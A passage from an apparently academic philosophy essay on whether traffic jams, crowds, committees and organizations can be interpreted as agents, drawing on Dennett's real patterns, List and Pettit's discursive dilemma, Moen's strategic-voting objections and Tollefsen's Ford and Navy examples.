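A more serious worry is that the length of a description depends on the language used. Someone could devise a language in which "it wants to go upstream" takes one bit and "it moves backwards" takes several hundred, so the desire would give the shorter description of the jam. Information theory limits this effect. Anything written in one general-purpose programming language can be translated into another by adding a translator to the message, so the choice of language can change the shortest length by no more than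 the length of the translator, which is fixed however much data there is.

With only 1,320 bits of data, a fixed advantage of several hundred bits could still reverse the result, so an interpretivist should ask what happens as observations accumulate. Attributing a goal to the driver saves more bits with each closed road, which eventually outweighs any advantage that a language gives to describing the driver by habit. Attributing a desire to the jam saves nothing however long we observe it, so any advantage it gets from a biased language will never grow.

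### Rough descriptions

People rarely want an exact record of what someone did. Dennett accepts that we may want to know only that a frame contains bars with 25 per cent noise, not which dots are wrong. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate more. Both get rich, and Dennett concludes that both patterns are real.

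The money they win is closely related to the bits they save. If Jones stakes half of his money at even odds on each of the 900 dots, wins 675 times and loses 225 times, he multiplies it by 1.5⁶⁷⁵ × 0.5²²⁵, which is about 2¹⁷⁰. That is 170 doublings, and the efficient code also saves 170 bits, since it uses 730 where the bit map uses 900. A rough pattern can therefore pass the same test as an exact one, as long as it comes with an accurate estimate of how often it is right.

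According to Dennett, two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to a woman, Ella, and predict her behaviour equally well over the years, even though only one predicts that she will kill herself. If she does, the other may reasonably treat this as one of the errors he had allowed for. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which beliefs were really hers. This makes it harder to say exactly what someone believes, but it doesn't support attributing beliefs to the jam. Both interpretations of Ella predict her behaviour better than anything that leaves out her beliefs and desires, while no interpretation of the jam predicts better than the rule that it moves backwards.

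Rough descriptions create a problem for the idea that a simple account of something complicated is a compressed version of it. Millhouse, in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), argues that the practice of data scientists undermines Dennett's usual justification, which treats high-level models as compressed representations of fine-grained behaviour. "A jam is moving back at 20 km/h" is much shorter than a record of what every driver's feet did, but nobody could reconstruct the record from it, because some of the brevity comes from leaving things out. A fair comparison requires fixing in advance what both descriptions must predict, such as which cars are stopped at each step. The bit counts above were calculated for a fixed target of this kind, which everyday claims about what a company or a crowd wants usually lack.

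Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2021) suggests a different measure of how real a pattern is. In the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. A short program can find the jam by marking each run of stopped cars in the camera's record. It is hard to imagine a program that would find the jam's belief about which way is upstream, because there is no obvious state of the cars for it to look for. We would have to stipulate one, and the program would find the belief only because of that stipulation. The measure fits awkwardly with interpretivism, though, because it depends on how a system's physical states correspond to a pattern, and Dennett wanted to leave open whether anything in the brain corresponds to each belief.

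### Is any pattern not real?

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that neither compression nor successful prediction can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of measurements E can be written as E = A + R, where A is any pattern one chooses and R is whatever remains after subtracting it. Every data set therefore contains every pattern, with more or less noise.

Scientists make use of this, and one researcher may study what another treats as noise. From a single set of sea-level measurements, oceanographers extract a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. They also extract broad hills and valleys, with a difference of 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, which they attribute to uneven gravity. Tides, winds and currents account for smaller differences, such as the twenty centimetres between the two ends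 of the Panama Canal.

McAllister then supposes that some cause produces the pattern that compresses the data best. If we leave that cause alone and change everything else that affects the measurements, we can make the noise so large, or arrange it so awkwardly, that a pattern with no cause behind it compresses the data better. Yet the first cause still contributes the same pattern. On a road where drivers also keep stopping for lights and deliveries, mentioning a jam might save no bits, although the jam would still be there. McAllister concludes that compression is no guide to which patterns are real, and that all patterns are real because everything in the data has some cause.

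This is a good objection to relying on one set of data. It is especially awkward for interpretivists, because they can't say that compression is fallible evidence for a belief that exists independently of it. If a driver's steering fails, there may be no goal that compresses her car's path, but she still wants to get to work. An interpretivist has to count how she behaves in many conditions, including when the steering works.

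The conclusion that every pattern is real is less convincing. McAllister thinks that any limit on how much noise a real pattern may have would be arbitrary, but it isn't arbitrary to require that a pattern predict better than chance. Bars that predicted the dots in a frame no better than a coin toss would save no bits, and Jones would win nothing by betting on them. Dennett makes the same point about astrology, whose patterns have made people rich only by being sold to others. We could still call such bars a pattern in McAllister's sense, but that sense would then have nothing to do with prediction.

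Even if McAllister were right, his argument would only make it easier for a jam to be real, not for it to have beliefs or be an agent. Saying that the jam wants to go upstream doesn't divide the data into a new pattern and a new remainder, because the same entries are still right and the same 40 are still wrong.

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross had already proposed a stricter test, on which a pattern is real only if no more compact one yields the same predictions. McAllister objects that this allows just one real pattern in each data set, which seems wrong for the oceans. An interpretivist needs only the weaker condition that the intentional description saves bits for someone who already has the rival description. This saving can be measured with conditional Kolmogorov complexity, on which Suñé and Martínez (2021) base their criterion for real patterns in *Real Patterns and Indispensability*.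 K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as input. If y is the driver's usual route and the list of closures, her goal still shortens the description of her journeys, but if y is the 12-bit description of the jam, attributing a desire to the jam saves no further bits.

### Scoring agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues' algorithm, which judged whether a triangle on a grid was an agent or a device, was an early way to make this kind of comparison. Its penalties are code lengths in another unit, since dividing −ln P by ln 2 gives the number of bits an efficient code would use for something with probability P. The triangle has four possible moves, so listing them as they occur takes 2 bits per move, and that list is the bit map to compare with.

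| What the triangle did | List of moves | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 50 bits | 26 bits | 54 bits |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon | 132 bits | 121 bits | 104 bits |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 200 bits | 204 bits | 208 bits |

When the triangle runs in circles, attributing a goal to it takes more bits than listing its moves. When it wanders to the blue balloon, describing it as a device takes fewer bits than the list, and attributing a goal to it takes fewer still. An interpretivist needs this result to count the triangle as an agent. The random moves contain no pattern that would make either description shorter than the list.

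The agent's score has the same structure as the efficient code for the jam's exceptions. Suppose a triangle makes T moves, and k of them are not the best moves for reaching a given balloon. Specifying the number of mistakes takes log₂(T + 1) bits, and specifying when they happened takes log₂ C(T, k) bits. Further bits specify the move wherever several were equally good or equally bad, and identifying which of the four balloons was the target adds at most 2. A clumsy agent therefore takes more bits to describe than a competent one.

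The algorithm would have little information to use on a ring road. If we treat the jam as an object that moves back one car at a time, the rule "keep going the same way" predicts its moves, and no point on the ring would count as its destination.

Xu and Rivera (2024) later tried to extend the idea beyond small grids in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. A policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, can be picked at random. Alternatively, one can pick a reward at random and then a policy that is nearly the best for obtaining it. They count a policy as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. They trained a classifier to estimate this in artificial worlds with ten states, where the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. They also fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on mathematics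 problems, with training feedback on either a single word fragment or all of them, and found that a classifier could distinguish the resulting models by their internal activity.

The language-model result shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but these need not be goals. The definition also compares goal-directed policies only with randomly chosen ones. Random choice is a weak baseline, like the bit map, because many simple mechanical rules are more orderly than that. The device hypothesis of Orseau and colleagues was a better baseline because it included rules such as turning at every wall.

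Other researchers define agency without measuring the length of a description. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Kenton and colleagues (2023), which counts a system as an agent if it would act differently once it knew that its actions had different effects. The woman driving to work meets this condition, since she would change her route if she learned that her usual turn now led to a dead end. The jam does not meet it, because as long as cars kept arriving, it would move back at the same speed whatever lay behind it.

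## The crowd and the committee: requiring rationality from the group

Unlike a traffic jam, a crowd is often easier to predict when we attribute a desire to it. Some interpretivists therefore require more than a short description of a group's behavior, and count the group as an agent only if it meets standards of rationality as a whole.

### Running for shelter

The park example comes from the philosopher John Searle, in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990). People are scattered on the grass when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each of them intends to reach it, whatever the others do. Searle then imagines dancers in an outdoor ballet who converge on the same spot because the choreography calls for it. Their movements could be identical to the runners', but only the dancers are doing something together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared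 Agency* adds that the runners may coordinate a little, since people tend not to collide, but that this doesn't make their run a joint action.

Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, points out that sentences about groups often have two readings. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it, perhaps on different days (the distributive reading), or that we sang it together (the collective reading). On the distributive reading, "the crowd wanted to stay dry" means that each person in it wanted to stay dry, which is enough to explain why they all ran. The philosopher Luke Roelofs likewise suggests that when we talk about what such a crowd wanted, we may only be summarising the states of the individuals.

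Attributing the desire to each member takes no more information than attributing it to the group, as with the crowd leaving the stadium. The two attributions can also lead to different predictions. Suppose thirty people run to the shelter and it has room for twenty. A group that wanted to keep its members dry might squeeze together or take turns, whereas thirty people who each want to stay dry will probably leave the last ten in the rain.

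Neither Searle nor Ludwig thinks the dancers are a better candidate for a group agent. Searle holds that all consciousness is in individual minds, so whatever makes the dancing a joint action must be in each dancer's mind. In his example, two cooks make a hollandaise sauce, with Smith pouring while Jones stirs. If Jones merely notices Smith pouring and takes advantage of it, they aren't making the sauce together. Ludwig thinks the missing element is an intention, in each cook, that the two of them make it. Such an intention is about the pair but belongs to one person, so it doesn't require a third agent made up of Smith and Jones.

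Ludwig also rejects group agents for a more general reason. He thinks a state is mental only if it is conscious or disposed to produce conscious states. Interpretivists don't accept this, but they can still agree that acting together isn't enough. They can distinguish the dancers from the runners by what each group would do if circumstances changed. The two scenes might look the same on film, but if the rain stopped halfway through, the runners would slow down and the dancers would carry on.

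### How readily people see intentions in groups

A moving crowd can look as if it has a purpose, but this impression may not be good evidence that it has one. Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres reported in 1999 that people describe groups of shapes moving on a screen in terms of goals, much as they describe single shapes. In *Individuals' and groups' intentions in the medial prefrontal cortex*, Chaminade, Kawato and Frith (2011) showed eleven volunteers 20 dots moving at random, and for 3.5 seconds made 13 of the dots move in relation to one another, so that they seemed to follow a leader, form a group or chase one dot. The program produced these patterns by biasing the dots' random movement towards a target, such as one of the other dots.

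The volunteers identified these displays as group behaviour 92 per cent of the time, but they had practised beforehand, and "group" was one of the five answers offered. The result shows that they could recognise the displays, but not that they would have attributed intentions to the dots unprompted. In brain scans, one part of the medial frontal cortex responded both to these displays and to dots depicting a single person walking or running. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* reports that brain regions involved in thinking about minds are as active when people think about group agents as when they think about individuals. Observers' brains may respond in these ways whether or not the group has a mind.

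People don't see an object as an agent if it moves by itself but at random, according to earlier research reviewed in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*. They do if it goes around an obstacle to reach a target or responds to what another object does. But a crowd running for shelter gives observers plenty of these cues, because each person in it avoids benches and makes way for others.

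*Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues, 2026) reports on public performances by small tabletop robots, drones and robots about as large as people. The robots had no central controller, and each followed local rules, such as keeping a set distance from its neighbours. In a questionnaire completed by 54 people, spectators often said that the tabletop robots were helping one another or had shared objectives. Some saw the large robots as trying to control territory and dominate the human performers.

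Three of the behaviours used the same code on all three kinds of robot. In one, the robots repeatedly moved apart and came back together. A cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots and 26.9 on the drones, almost entirely because the drones' control program ran more slowly. We can predict that difference by counting program steps, but not from a shared objective. Spectators found meaning much more readily in the tabletop robots' movements than in the other robots', with odds of a higher rating about four times as great. The robots also differed in size, sound, covering and staging, so Imran and colleagues can't say what caused the difference in ratings. But the result suggests that the impression of purpose depends on much besides the rules the robots follow.

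Judgements about organizations are also affected by whether the outcome is harmful or helpful. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, asked 102 people about a company board that adopts a new programme in the interests of the company and its shareholders, even though every member personally opposes it and tries to stop it. When the programme harmed the environment, 76 per cent of participants judged that the board had harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped the environment, only 23 per cent judged the help intentional.

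The participants can't have been adding up the members' intentions, since no member wanted the programme. Michael and Szigeti conclude that people ordinarily attribute intentions to groups themselves, but grant that people may be wrong to do so. An interpretivist has a further reason for caution, because the board makes the same decision for the same reason in both stories, and so its intentions predict its behaviour equally well in both. The difference between 76 and 23 per cent must come from something other than predictive success, presumably the participants' moral reaction to the outcome.

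Critics should be careful too, because they rely on similar impressions when they deny that crowds have beliefs.

### What List and Pettit require

List and Pettit hold that a group must meet three conditions to count as an agent, however it looks to observers. It must have representations, have motivations, and act on both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* describes these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient, so a company, trade union, church or university that meets them would need nothing else, such as consciousness, to be an agent.

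However, an internal state must meet certain conditions to count as a representation or a motivation. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit hold that an agent's representations must respond to evidence. For example, someone who believes a shop is open should stop believing it on seeing the shutters down. The agent's actions must serve its goals, given what it believes. Its attitudes must also be consistent with one another, both at any one time and as it forms new ones. An organization fails this last requirement if it approves a plan on Monday and blocks it on Tuesday without new information or a change of mind.

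These standards don't require much intelligence. One of List and Pettit's introductory examples is a small robot that moves around a table and stands up any cylinder it detects lying on its side. It represents the positions of the cylinders, acts to keep them upright, and has so few attitudes that they hardly ever conflict. Consistency is much harder for a group that answers many related questions by voting.

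### Three members and three questions

Suppose three members of a university department are deciding whether to offer a candidate a job. The committee's policy is to make an offer only to people who are good at both teaching and research. Let p be "the candidate is a good teacher" and q be "the candidate is a good researcher".

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
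| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority votes are inconsistent even though each member's answers are consistent. If the committee takes all three majority votes as its own view, it accepts that the candidate is a good teacher and a good researcher, but denies that the candidate is both. We can't explain this combination of views as a summary of what the members think, as we could with the crowd in the park, because no member holds it.

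It also makes the committee hard to predict from the intentional stance, because its decision depends on how the chair happens to phrase the question. Someone who had read the minutes of its votes on p and q would expect it to offer the job, but if the chair then put "p and q" to a vote, the committee would not make an offer.

A different voting rule won't necessarily keep the committee consistent. List and Pettit proved a general theorem about this in 2002, and the three-member case shows how it works. Suppose that a rule gives every member equal weight, treats every statement in the same way, and always accepts either a statement or its denial. Two of the three members accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". Because each statement has the same number of supporters, the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the committee contradicts itself.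 If it rejects them, the committee has to say that p is false, q is false, and p and q are both true, which is also a contradiction.

The committee can avoid inconsistency only by giving something up. If it requires unanimity, it has no view on any of the three questions. If A decides everything, the members no longer have equal weight. It could also vote only on p and q and deduce the third answer, which here would mean offering the job.

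However, deducing the answer gives members a reason to vote insincerely. B opposes the offer and can prevent it by voting against p, even though B thinks the candidate teaches well. The committee would then reject p by two to one, and its official view of the candidate's teaching would depend on B's opinion of the research. The philosopher Lars Moen argues that List and Pettit don't fully appreciate the implications of strategic behaviour among members, and denies that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict what they do.

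List and Pettit describe another procedure, in which the members take a straw vote on each question and compare the result with the committee's earlier positions. If the result conflicts with them, the members discuss which position to change and vote on that. In this case, the committee has already accepted p and accepted q when the straw vote on "p and q" goes two to one against. It can restore consistency by accepting "p and q" after all, or by withdrawing p or q.

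If each member now votes for the option that matches their own opinion, each option gets one vote. A wants to offer the job, B wants to withdraw q, and C wants to withdraw p, so someone has to compromise. Suppose A agrees to withdraw q because the committee has seen less evidence about the candidate's research than about the teaching. The committee now holds that the candidate is a good teacher but not a good researcher, and it makes no offer. These positions are consistent, although A and C still think privately that the candidate is a good researcher. Any other consistent set of answers would also have gone against a majority of the members on at least one question.

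For Pettit, this is why group agency is hard to achieve. The members have to keep track of what the committee has decided, notice when a new decision conflicts with an old one, and sometimes act on a view that most of them reject. If someone with an equally strong research record applies next month, the committee should turn that person down too, unless it reconsiders its view of what counts as good research. An outsider who has read the minutes can then predict the decision, which was impossible when the committee only recorded three majorities.

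### Markets and electorates

Pettit thinks that talk of what markets and electorates want is only figurative, but he doesn't think this about groups in general. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), he rejects three views: that all ascriptions of agency to groups are metaphors, that the agency really belongs to particular individuals, and that social theory could do without group agents. Pettit (2023) still counts the states that rule societies as group agents. So he needs a reason for treating a government as an agent but not the electorate that chose it.

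The committee's problem gives us a reason to doubt that an electorate is an agent. In three referendums, voters might approve a tax cut, approve new hospitals, and reject the borrowing that would pay for both. Each result may accurately record what most people want, but the electorate has no procedure for noticing the conflict or deciding which result to give up. The government may have to do this, and if it does, the government rather than the electorate behaves like an agent.

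Markets are harder to exclude on these grounds, because trading can keep prices consistent without anyone intending it. Suppose one betting contract pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and another pays a dollar if it doesn't. If they sell for 55 and 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.15 and will have to pay out only $1 whatever the weather. Traders will keep doing this until the two prices add up to about a dollar. The prices also respond to evidence, such as a new weather forecast.

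A betting market can therefore meet two of List and Pettit's standards fairly well, but it has no goal that it acts on. When its prices imply a 70 per cent chance of rain, the traders act on that likelihood, each for their own profit, but the market itself does not. This lack of a goal is a better reason than inconsistency for saying that such a market is an agent only figuratively.

### How much rationality is enough?

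If agents had to be perfectly consistent, there would be very few of them. A company may tell its staff that it can't afford higher wages while its directors approve an expensive new headquarters. Most people have some conflicting beliefs that they have never compared. List and Pettit require only that an agent be rational enough, at least in favourable conditions.

A moderate standard doesn't exclude animals either. A dog that saw someone bury a bone will dig there, and if it finds nothing it will try somewhere else. It responds to evidence and acts for a goal. It probably never faces the committee's problem, because that arises only for something that separately judges p, q and their conjunction.

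Unfortunately, the crowd in the park also passes this moderate test. It "believes" that it is raining and that the shelter is dry, it "wants" to stay dry, and it runs to the shelter. If the door is locked, it tries the café. It never contradicts itself, because it has only one desire and two or three beliefs. Consistency is hardest for groups with views on many connected questions, and these are the groups that most resemble agents, so a company may fail the test even though the crowd passes it.

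To exclude the crowd, an interpretivist has to ask how it would behave if its members disagreed. Suppose half the people in the park are wearing waterproofs and want to carry on with their football match. When it rains, they keep playing while the others run, and the crowd as a whole no longer wants anything. The hiring committee still has a position when its members disagree, and acts on it. Similarly, the dog may be both hungry and afraid, but it either approaches the food or backs away.

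An election produces a winner however divided the voters are, so disagreement alone doesn't prevent an electorate from counting as an agent. An electorate differs from a committee in how it responds to inconsistency. If someone points out to the committee that its views of two candidates are inconsistent, we can predict that it will change one view or find a relevant difference between the candidates. We have no reason to expect the same of an electorate. A company that contradicts itself can meet this requirement as long as it tends to correct contradictions once an auditor or a journalist finds them.

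Interpretivists can use both tests without giving up their view, because the tests concern what the group does, not what it is made of. But applying them takes more than watching the group once. An observer who sees the crowd only on a day when everyone wants to stay dry cannot tell whether it could settle a disagreement.

### Does the requirement presuppose an agent?

Demanding consistency from a group to find out whether it is an agent is somewhat suspicious. If a pollster asks three strangers the committee's three questions and gets the same answers, two of them accept p, two accept q, and one accepts both, but nobody has contradicted themselves. The majorities conflict only if we treat them as the opinions of a single thing, which seems to assume that the group is already an agent.

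An interpretivist can treat the assumption as a hypothesis. We suppose that the three people have a single, fairly consistent set of views, use those views to predict their next decisions, and check how accurate the predictions are. They will be poor for the strangers, because nothing leads them to bring later answers into line with earlier ones, and better for a committee that revises its positions. We don't need to know beforehand which group is an agent, just as Orseau and colleagues' observer worked without being told whether the triangle on its grid was an agent.

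Criticism is different, because telling a group that it ought to have been more consistent does seem to assume that someone is there to take the advice. But we can often address the criticism to the members instead. A, B and C have agreed to run a committee that judges applicants by the same standard, and a candidate who gets an inconsistent verdict can complain that they haven't done so.

Pettit says a set of individuals becomes a group agent when it "gets its act together" by undertaking to reason at the collective level. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, says this raises a bootstrapping puzzle, because it is hard to see how a collective could take that step unless it were already an agent.

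On Ludwig's account of joint action, two cooks can make a sauce together because each intends that they make it, without the pair being an agent. In the same way, committee members A, B and C can each intend that they follow the straw-vote procedure, and can start following it before the committee has any views. After a year, the committee may have made many decisions and kept them consistent, including some that most members disagree with. Ludwig would still say that there are only three agents. To show that the committee is a fourth, an interpretivist has to find something that can be predicted from the committee's views but not from the members' own attitudes.

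## Ford and the Navy: does interpreting the group add to interpreting its members?

Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, gives two examples in which an observer seems to make sense of an organization without considering anyone inside it. In one, fuel prices rise and the observer asks what the Ford Motor Company will do. Ford wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles and believes that people are less likely to buy them when fuel is expensive. If Ford is rational, it will discount those vehicles. In the other, the Navy sometimes fires at other ships during a blockade. It publishes rules of engagement, which Tollefsen treats as embodying the Navy's own point of view. Under these rules, the Navy fires in certain conditions at anyone it believes to have hostile intent, so an observer who has read them can explain the gunfire.

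Neither account mentions an executive or an officer. Strohmaier (2019) points out in *Two theories of group agency* that Tollefsen thinks the interpreter can ignore what Ford's president and managers say to one another and attend only to what the company does.

The Ford prediction is a weak test because we could make the same prediction from the generalization that car makers discount large vehicles when fuel prices rise, without attributing beliefs or goals to Ford. Attributing a goal to Ford would add more if Ford reached it in several ways. For example, if a new law banned discounts, Ford might offer cheap loans instead, or ship the vehicles to countries where fuel costs less. Even then, we might be able to predict all of this by interpreting Ford's executives.

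### The car and its driver

You can predict that the car ahead will stop at a red light and slow down in heavy traffic. Nobody concludes that the car has beliefs, because its driver controls what it does. According to the target challenge, an objection to Tollefsen's argument, we predict what organizations do in the same way. Executives decide Ford's prices and senior officers decide when the Navy fires, so we are really interpreting the executives and officers, and only indirectly predicting Ford and the Navy.

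This principle gives the right answer about Peacocke's brainless body, since the computer on Mars is responsible for its movements. But causal responsibility can't be enough to show that the beliefs belong to something else. A woman's brain is causally responsible for her catching the seven o'clock train, and we don't conclude that only her brain wanted to catch it. The objection works only if the responsible party is a separate system, as a driver is separate from a car, but Ford's executives are part of Ford. A driver can also get into another car and still want to reach the same place, whereas an executive who leaves Ford for Toyota will probably stop trying to sell Ford's trucks.

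To separate the Navy's attitudes from its officers', we can suppose that no officer personally thinks they should fire at a certain ship, but the rules require it and they fire. If we considered only the officers' opinions about the ship, we would wrongly predict that they would not fire. A defender of the target challenge can answer that the officers are also committed to obeying the rules, and that we can predict the gunfire from this commitment. The answer is reasonable, but it relies on the same rules that Tollefsen's interpreter uses. Whether we attribute the policy to the Navy or an intention to follow it to the officers, we predict the same gunfire from almost the same information.

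### A clause that may exclude groups too

The predictive power challenge is a further objection, which applies even if the observer really is interpreting Ford. An interpretation must give us predictive power we didn't already have, which is the clause that excluded the lectern. Once we have interpreted Ford's executives, we can already predict the discount, so we learn nothing new by attributing a belief and a desire to Ford. This redundancy problem leaves interpretivists with a dilemma. If they drop the clause, the lectern and the traffic jam count as agents, and agency is easy to attain. If they keep it, a company may fail to count for the same reason as the lectern.

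Choosing a group without bosses doesn't obviously help. Suppose a housing cooperative decides everything by consensus. A critic can say that if we know little about its members, we can't predict its decisions reliably, and if we know a lot about them, we can predict its decisions from what they want and believe.

The clause doesn't specify who must lack the predictive power. It can't be Nozick's Martians, who could predict us from physics alone, or people wouldn't have beliefs either. Still, the critic has a better case against companies than against people, because hardly anyone can predict a neighbour from her neurons, but we interpret executives all the time, by the same method we would use on the company. Whether interpreting the company is redundant depends on how much we would have to find out about its executives.

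### One decision, many combinations of members

Interpretivists can reply that many combinations of members may produce the same decision. If nine directors vote on a discount by simple majority, 256 of the 512 possible voting patterns result in approval. An observer who predicts that Ford will offer the discount doesn't need to know which of the 256 will occur.

However, "most of the directors want the discount" covers the same 256 patterns and attributes nothing to Ford. The reply needs a case in which no such summary of the members' views gives the group's decision. One such case is a committee that deduces a decision from its votes on other questions, like the hiring committee with inconsistent majorities. Suppose two three-member committees each vote separately on a candidate's teaching and research, and make an offer if both votes pass. In each committee, only one member wants to make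 an offer. In the first, one opponent doubts only the teaching and the other doubts only the research, so both votes pass and the candidate gets an offer. In the second, both opponents doubt the research, so that vote fails and there is no offer.

We therefore can't predict what either committee will do by counting the members who want to make the offer. To predict the decision from the members, we need the procedure and six facts: each member's view of the teaching and of the research. Someone who has read in the minutes that the committee approved both needs only those two facts and the procedure. List and Spiekermann make the general point in *Methodological individualism and holism in political science* (2013). They accept that political events result from what individuals think and do, but argue that describing the individuals can leave out things that matter to an explanation.

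The critic can still collect the six facts and work out the decision. This reply therefore shows that interpreting the committee takes less work than interpreting its members, and that the difference grows with the number of members and questions. It does not show that the committee's behaviour is unpredictable from its members.

### Knowing the rules but not the officers

Often nobody can collect the facts about the members. Suppose a merchant captain approaching the blockade has read the Navy's rules but knows nothing about its officers. The captain can still predict that the Navy will fire if the ship ignores a final warning. This case answers the critic's claim that we can't reliably predict a group whose members we know little about. The captain does assume that the officers usually obey the rules, but officers in most navies do. The captain's predictions about this navy in particular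 are based on its rules and would be the same if other officers were on duty.

This helps Tollefsen less if the captain only matches a situation to a published rule. That is closer to predicting that an alarm clock set for six will ring at six, which takes only the design stance. Attributing a goal to the Navy becomes useful when the rules don't settle what it will do. For example, if smugglers start using fishing boats because the rules exempt them, the captain can predict that the Navy will narrow the exemption, since it wants to stop the smuggling.

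The other limit is that the captain could predict this equally well by assuming that whoever is in command wants to stop the smuggling. That assumption is about people, though the captain can't name them, and it requires no more information. Similarly, we can predict Ford's discounts and cheap loans by assuming that whoever runs Ford wants it to make money. In both of Tollefsen's examples, we can expect the organization's leaders to share its goal while doing their jobs. Interpreting the group adds more where its position differs from what its members would each choose, as in the committee that makes an offer only one member wants.

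### A party that denies what its members believe

In those cases, members also have the most reason to manipulate the result. Moen (2019) argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that such manipulation makes groups hard to predict from the intentional stance. In Moen's example, a political party is deciding whether to support policies that reduce greenhouse-gas emissions. Its members vote on whether emissions cause global warming and on whether, if they do, the party should support the policies. The party will support the policies only if it accepts both statements.

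| | Emissions cause warming | If so, support the policies | Support the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | believes yes, votes no | no | no |
| C | believes yes, votes no | no | no |
| Party | no | no | no |

The evidence for warming is overwhelming and all three members believe that warming is happening, but the party officially denies it. Someone who treated the party as a rational agent would expect it to accept the evidence. Moen thinks we can explain the denial only by looking at B and C, who care about blocking the policies and not about the party's view of climate science.

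B and C didn't need to lie, since they outvote A on the second statement. According to Moen, they lie because they aren't sure how the others will vote, and lying protects them and has little downside. The protection is slight, because B's lie changes the outcome only if both others accept the second statement and exactly one of them rejects the first. On the hiring committee, by contrast, one false vote about the candidate's teaching was enough to prevent an offer.

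A more serious difficulty for Moen is that a false belief can be easy to predict. Moen compares the party with Linda, who denies that emissions cause warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does now. According to Moen, the difference is that Linda doesn't contain smaller agents who misrepresent their views. But that difference concerns how the denial comes about, and interpretivists ask whether we can predict it. If we know that Linda dislikes the consequences of accepting the evidence, we can expect her to deny it. We can also expect a party that opposes climate policies to deny the evidence, and use that to predict its speeches and manifesto. The party doesn't meet List and Pettit's requirement that an agent's representations respond to evidence, but on this subject Linda doesn't either.

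List and Pettit recognise that members may vote strategically, and say that a group should make honesty worthwhile. They prove that honest voting is safe if the group decides each question independently of the others, and if additional support for a statement can never cause the group to reject it. But a group that deduces some answers from others breaks the independence condition. List and Pettit also suggest encouraging members to care more about the reasons for a decision and less about the outcome. Moen objects that this makes group agency an ideal, when the intentional stance is supposed to work on groups as they are. The force of this objection depends on how often members lie, which we can't learn from examples of possible votes.

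Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, makes a stronger claim, using a case in which majorities accept two premises but reject the conclusion that follows from them. The group could vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly. These procedures would give different results if members voted honestly, but Moen argues that what members care about matters more than the procedure. Under either one, the group accepts the conclusion if the two members who reject it care most about the premises they accept, and rejects it if they care most about the conclusion. Moen therefore says we should explain the decision by the members' preferences and treat the group agent as at most a useful fiction. Moen also objects to List and Pettit's comparison of members to neurons, because neurons don't act strategically.

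This is a good reason to find out what members want before predicting a vote. But Moen often works backwards from the result, inferring that a member who controls the agenda cared about the conclusion if the group rejects it, and about a premise if the group accepts it. Moen says we can see the outcome as that member's doing "whichever way it goes". An explanation that would fit either outcome has the same fault as the lectern's desire to stay where it is. The members' preferences are a rival to the group's recorded positions only if we know those preferences before the vote.

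### Two committees with the same members

The members' opinions may also fail to distinguish one group from another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* illustrates an argument by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert with a company whose Dress Code committee and Phone committee happen to have the same members. Each member thinks spandex is unsuitable for the office and knows that the others think so too. Yet it seems possible that only the Dress Code committee holds this view as a committee. If so, the members' personal opinions about spandex can't explain the difference between the two committees.

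Strohmaier uses a similar pair of committees to argue against interpretivism. A philosophy department fills its committees by drawing names from an urn, and by chance the teaching committee and the public engagement committee get the same five members. Strohmaier counts what the members do as the group's behaviour only if it involves something outside the group. If private discussions counted too, he argues, interpretivism would hardly differ from functionalism, which attributes beliefs on the basis of a system's internal states. Under his restriction, the two committees always behave identically.

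An email signed by the teaching committee shows which committee meant to send it, but if the teaching committee hides alarm clocks around the department to disrupt lectures, nothing about the clocks shows which committee planned the prank. Interpretivists can reply that dispositions count as well as actual behaviour, and that the teaching committee would own up if someone threatened its members with dismissal.

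Strohmaier's final case rules this reply out. Each committee can dissolve itself or the other merely by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that they will toss a coin. If it lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each intends to dissolve the other. It lands heads, and both committees immediately cease to exist. Before the toss, neither committee was disposed to give the right answer, and afterwards neither exists to give one. But the five members know what each committee intended, because they saw how the coin landed.

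An interpretivist could say that there was only one committee, but Strohmaier answers that the two had different duties. Denying that they had any intentions would be just as awkward, because ordinary committees are among the groups interpretivism was supposed to cover. The best reply is probably that there is no fact about which committee intended what. Strohmaier objects that the members have no doubt about this, but an interpretivist can accept everything they remember about the announcement and the coin without accepting that it settles the question. Dennett allows for such indeterminacy, and it is a minor concession here because both committees end whichever way the coin lands.

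### Opening the black box

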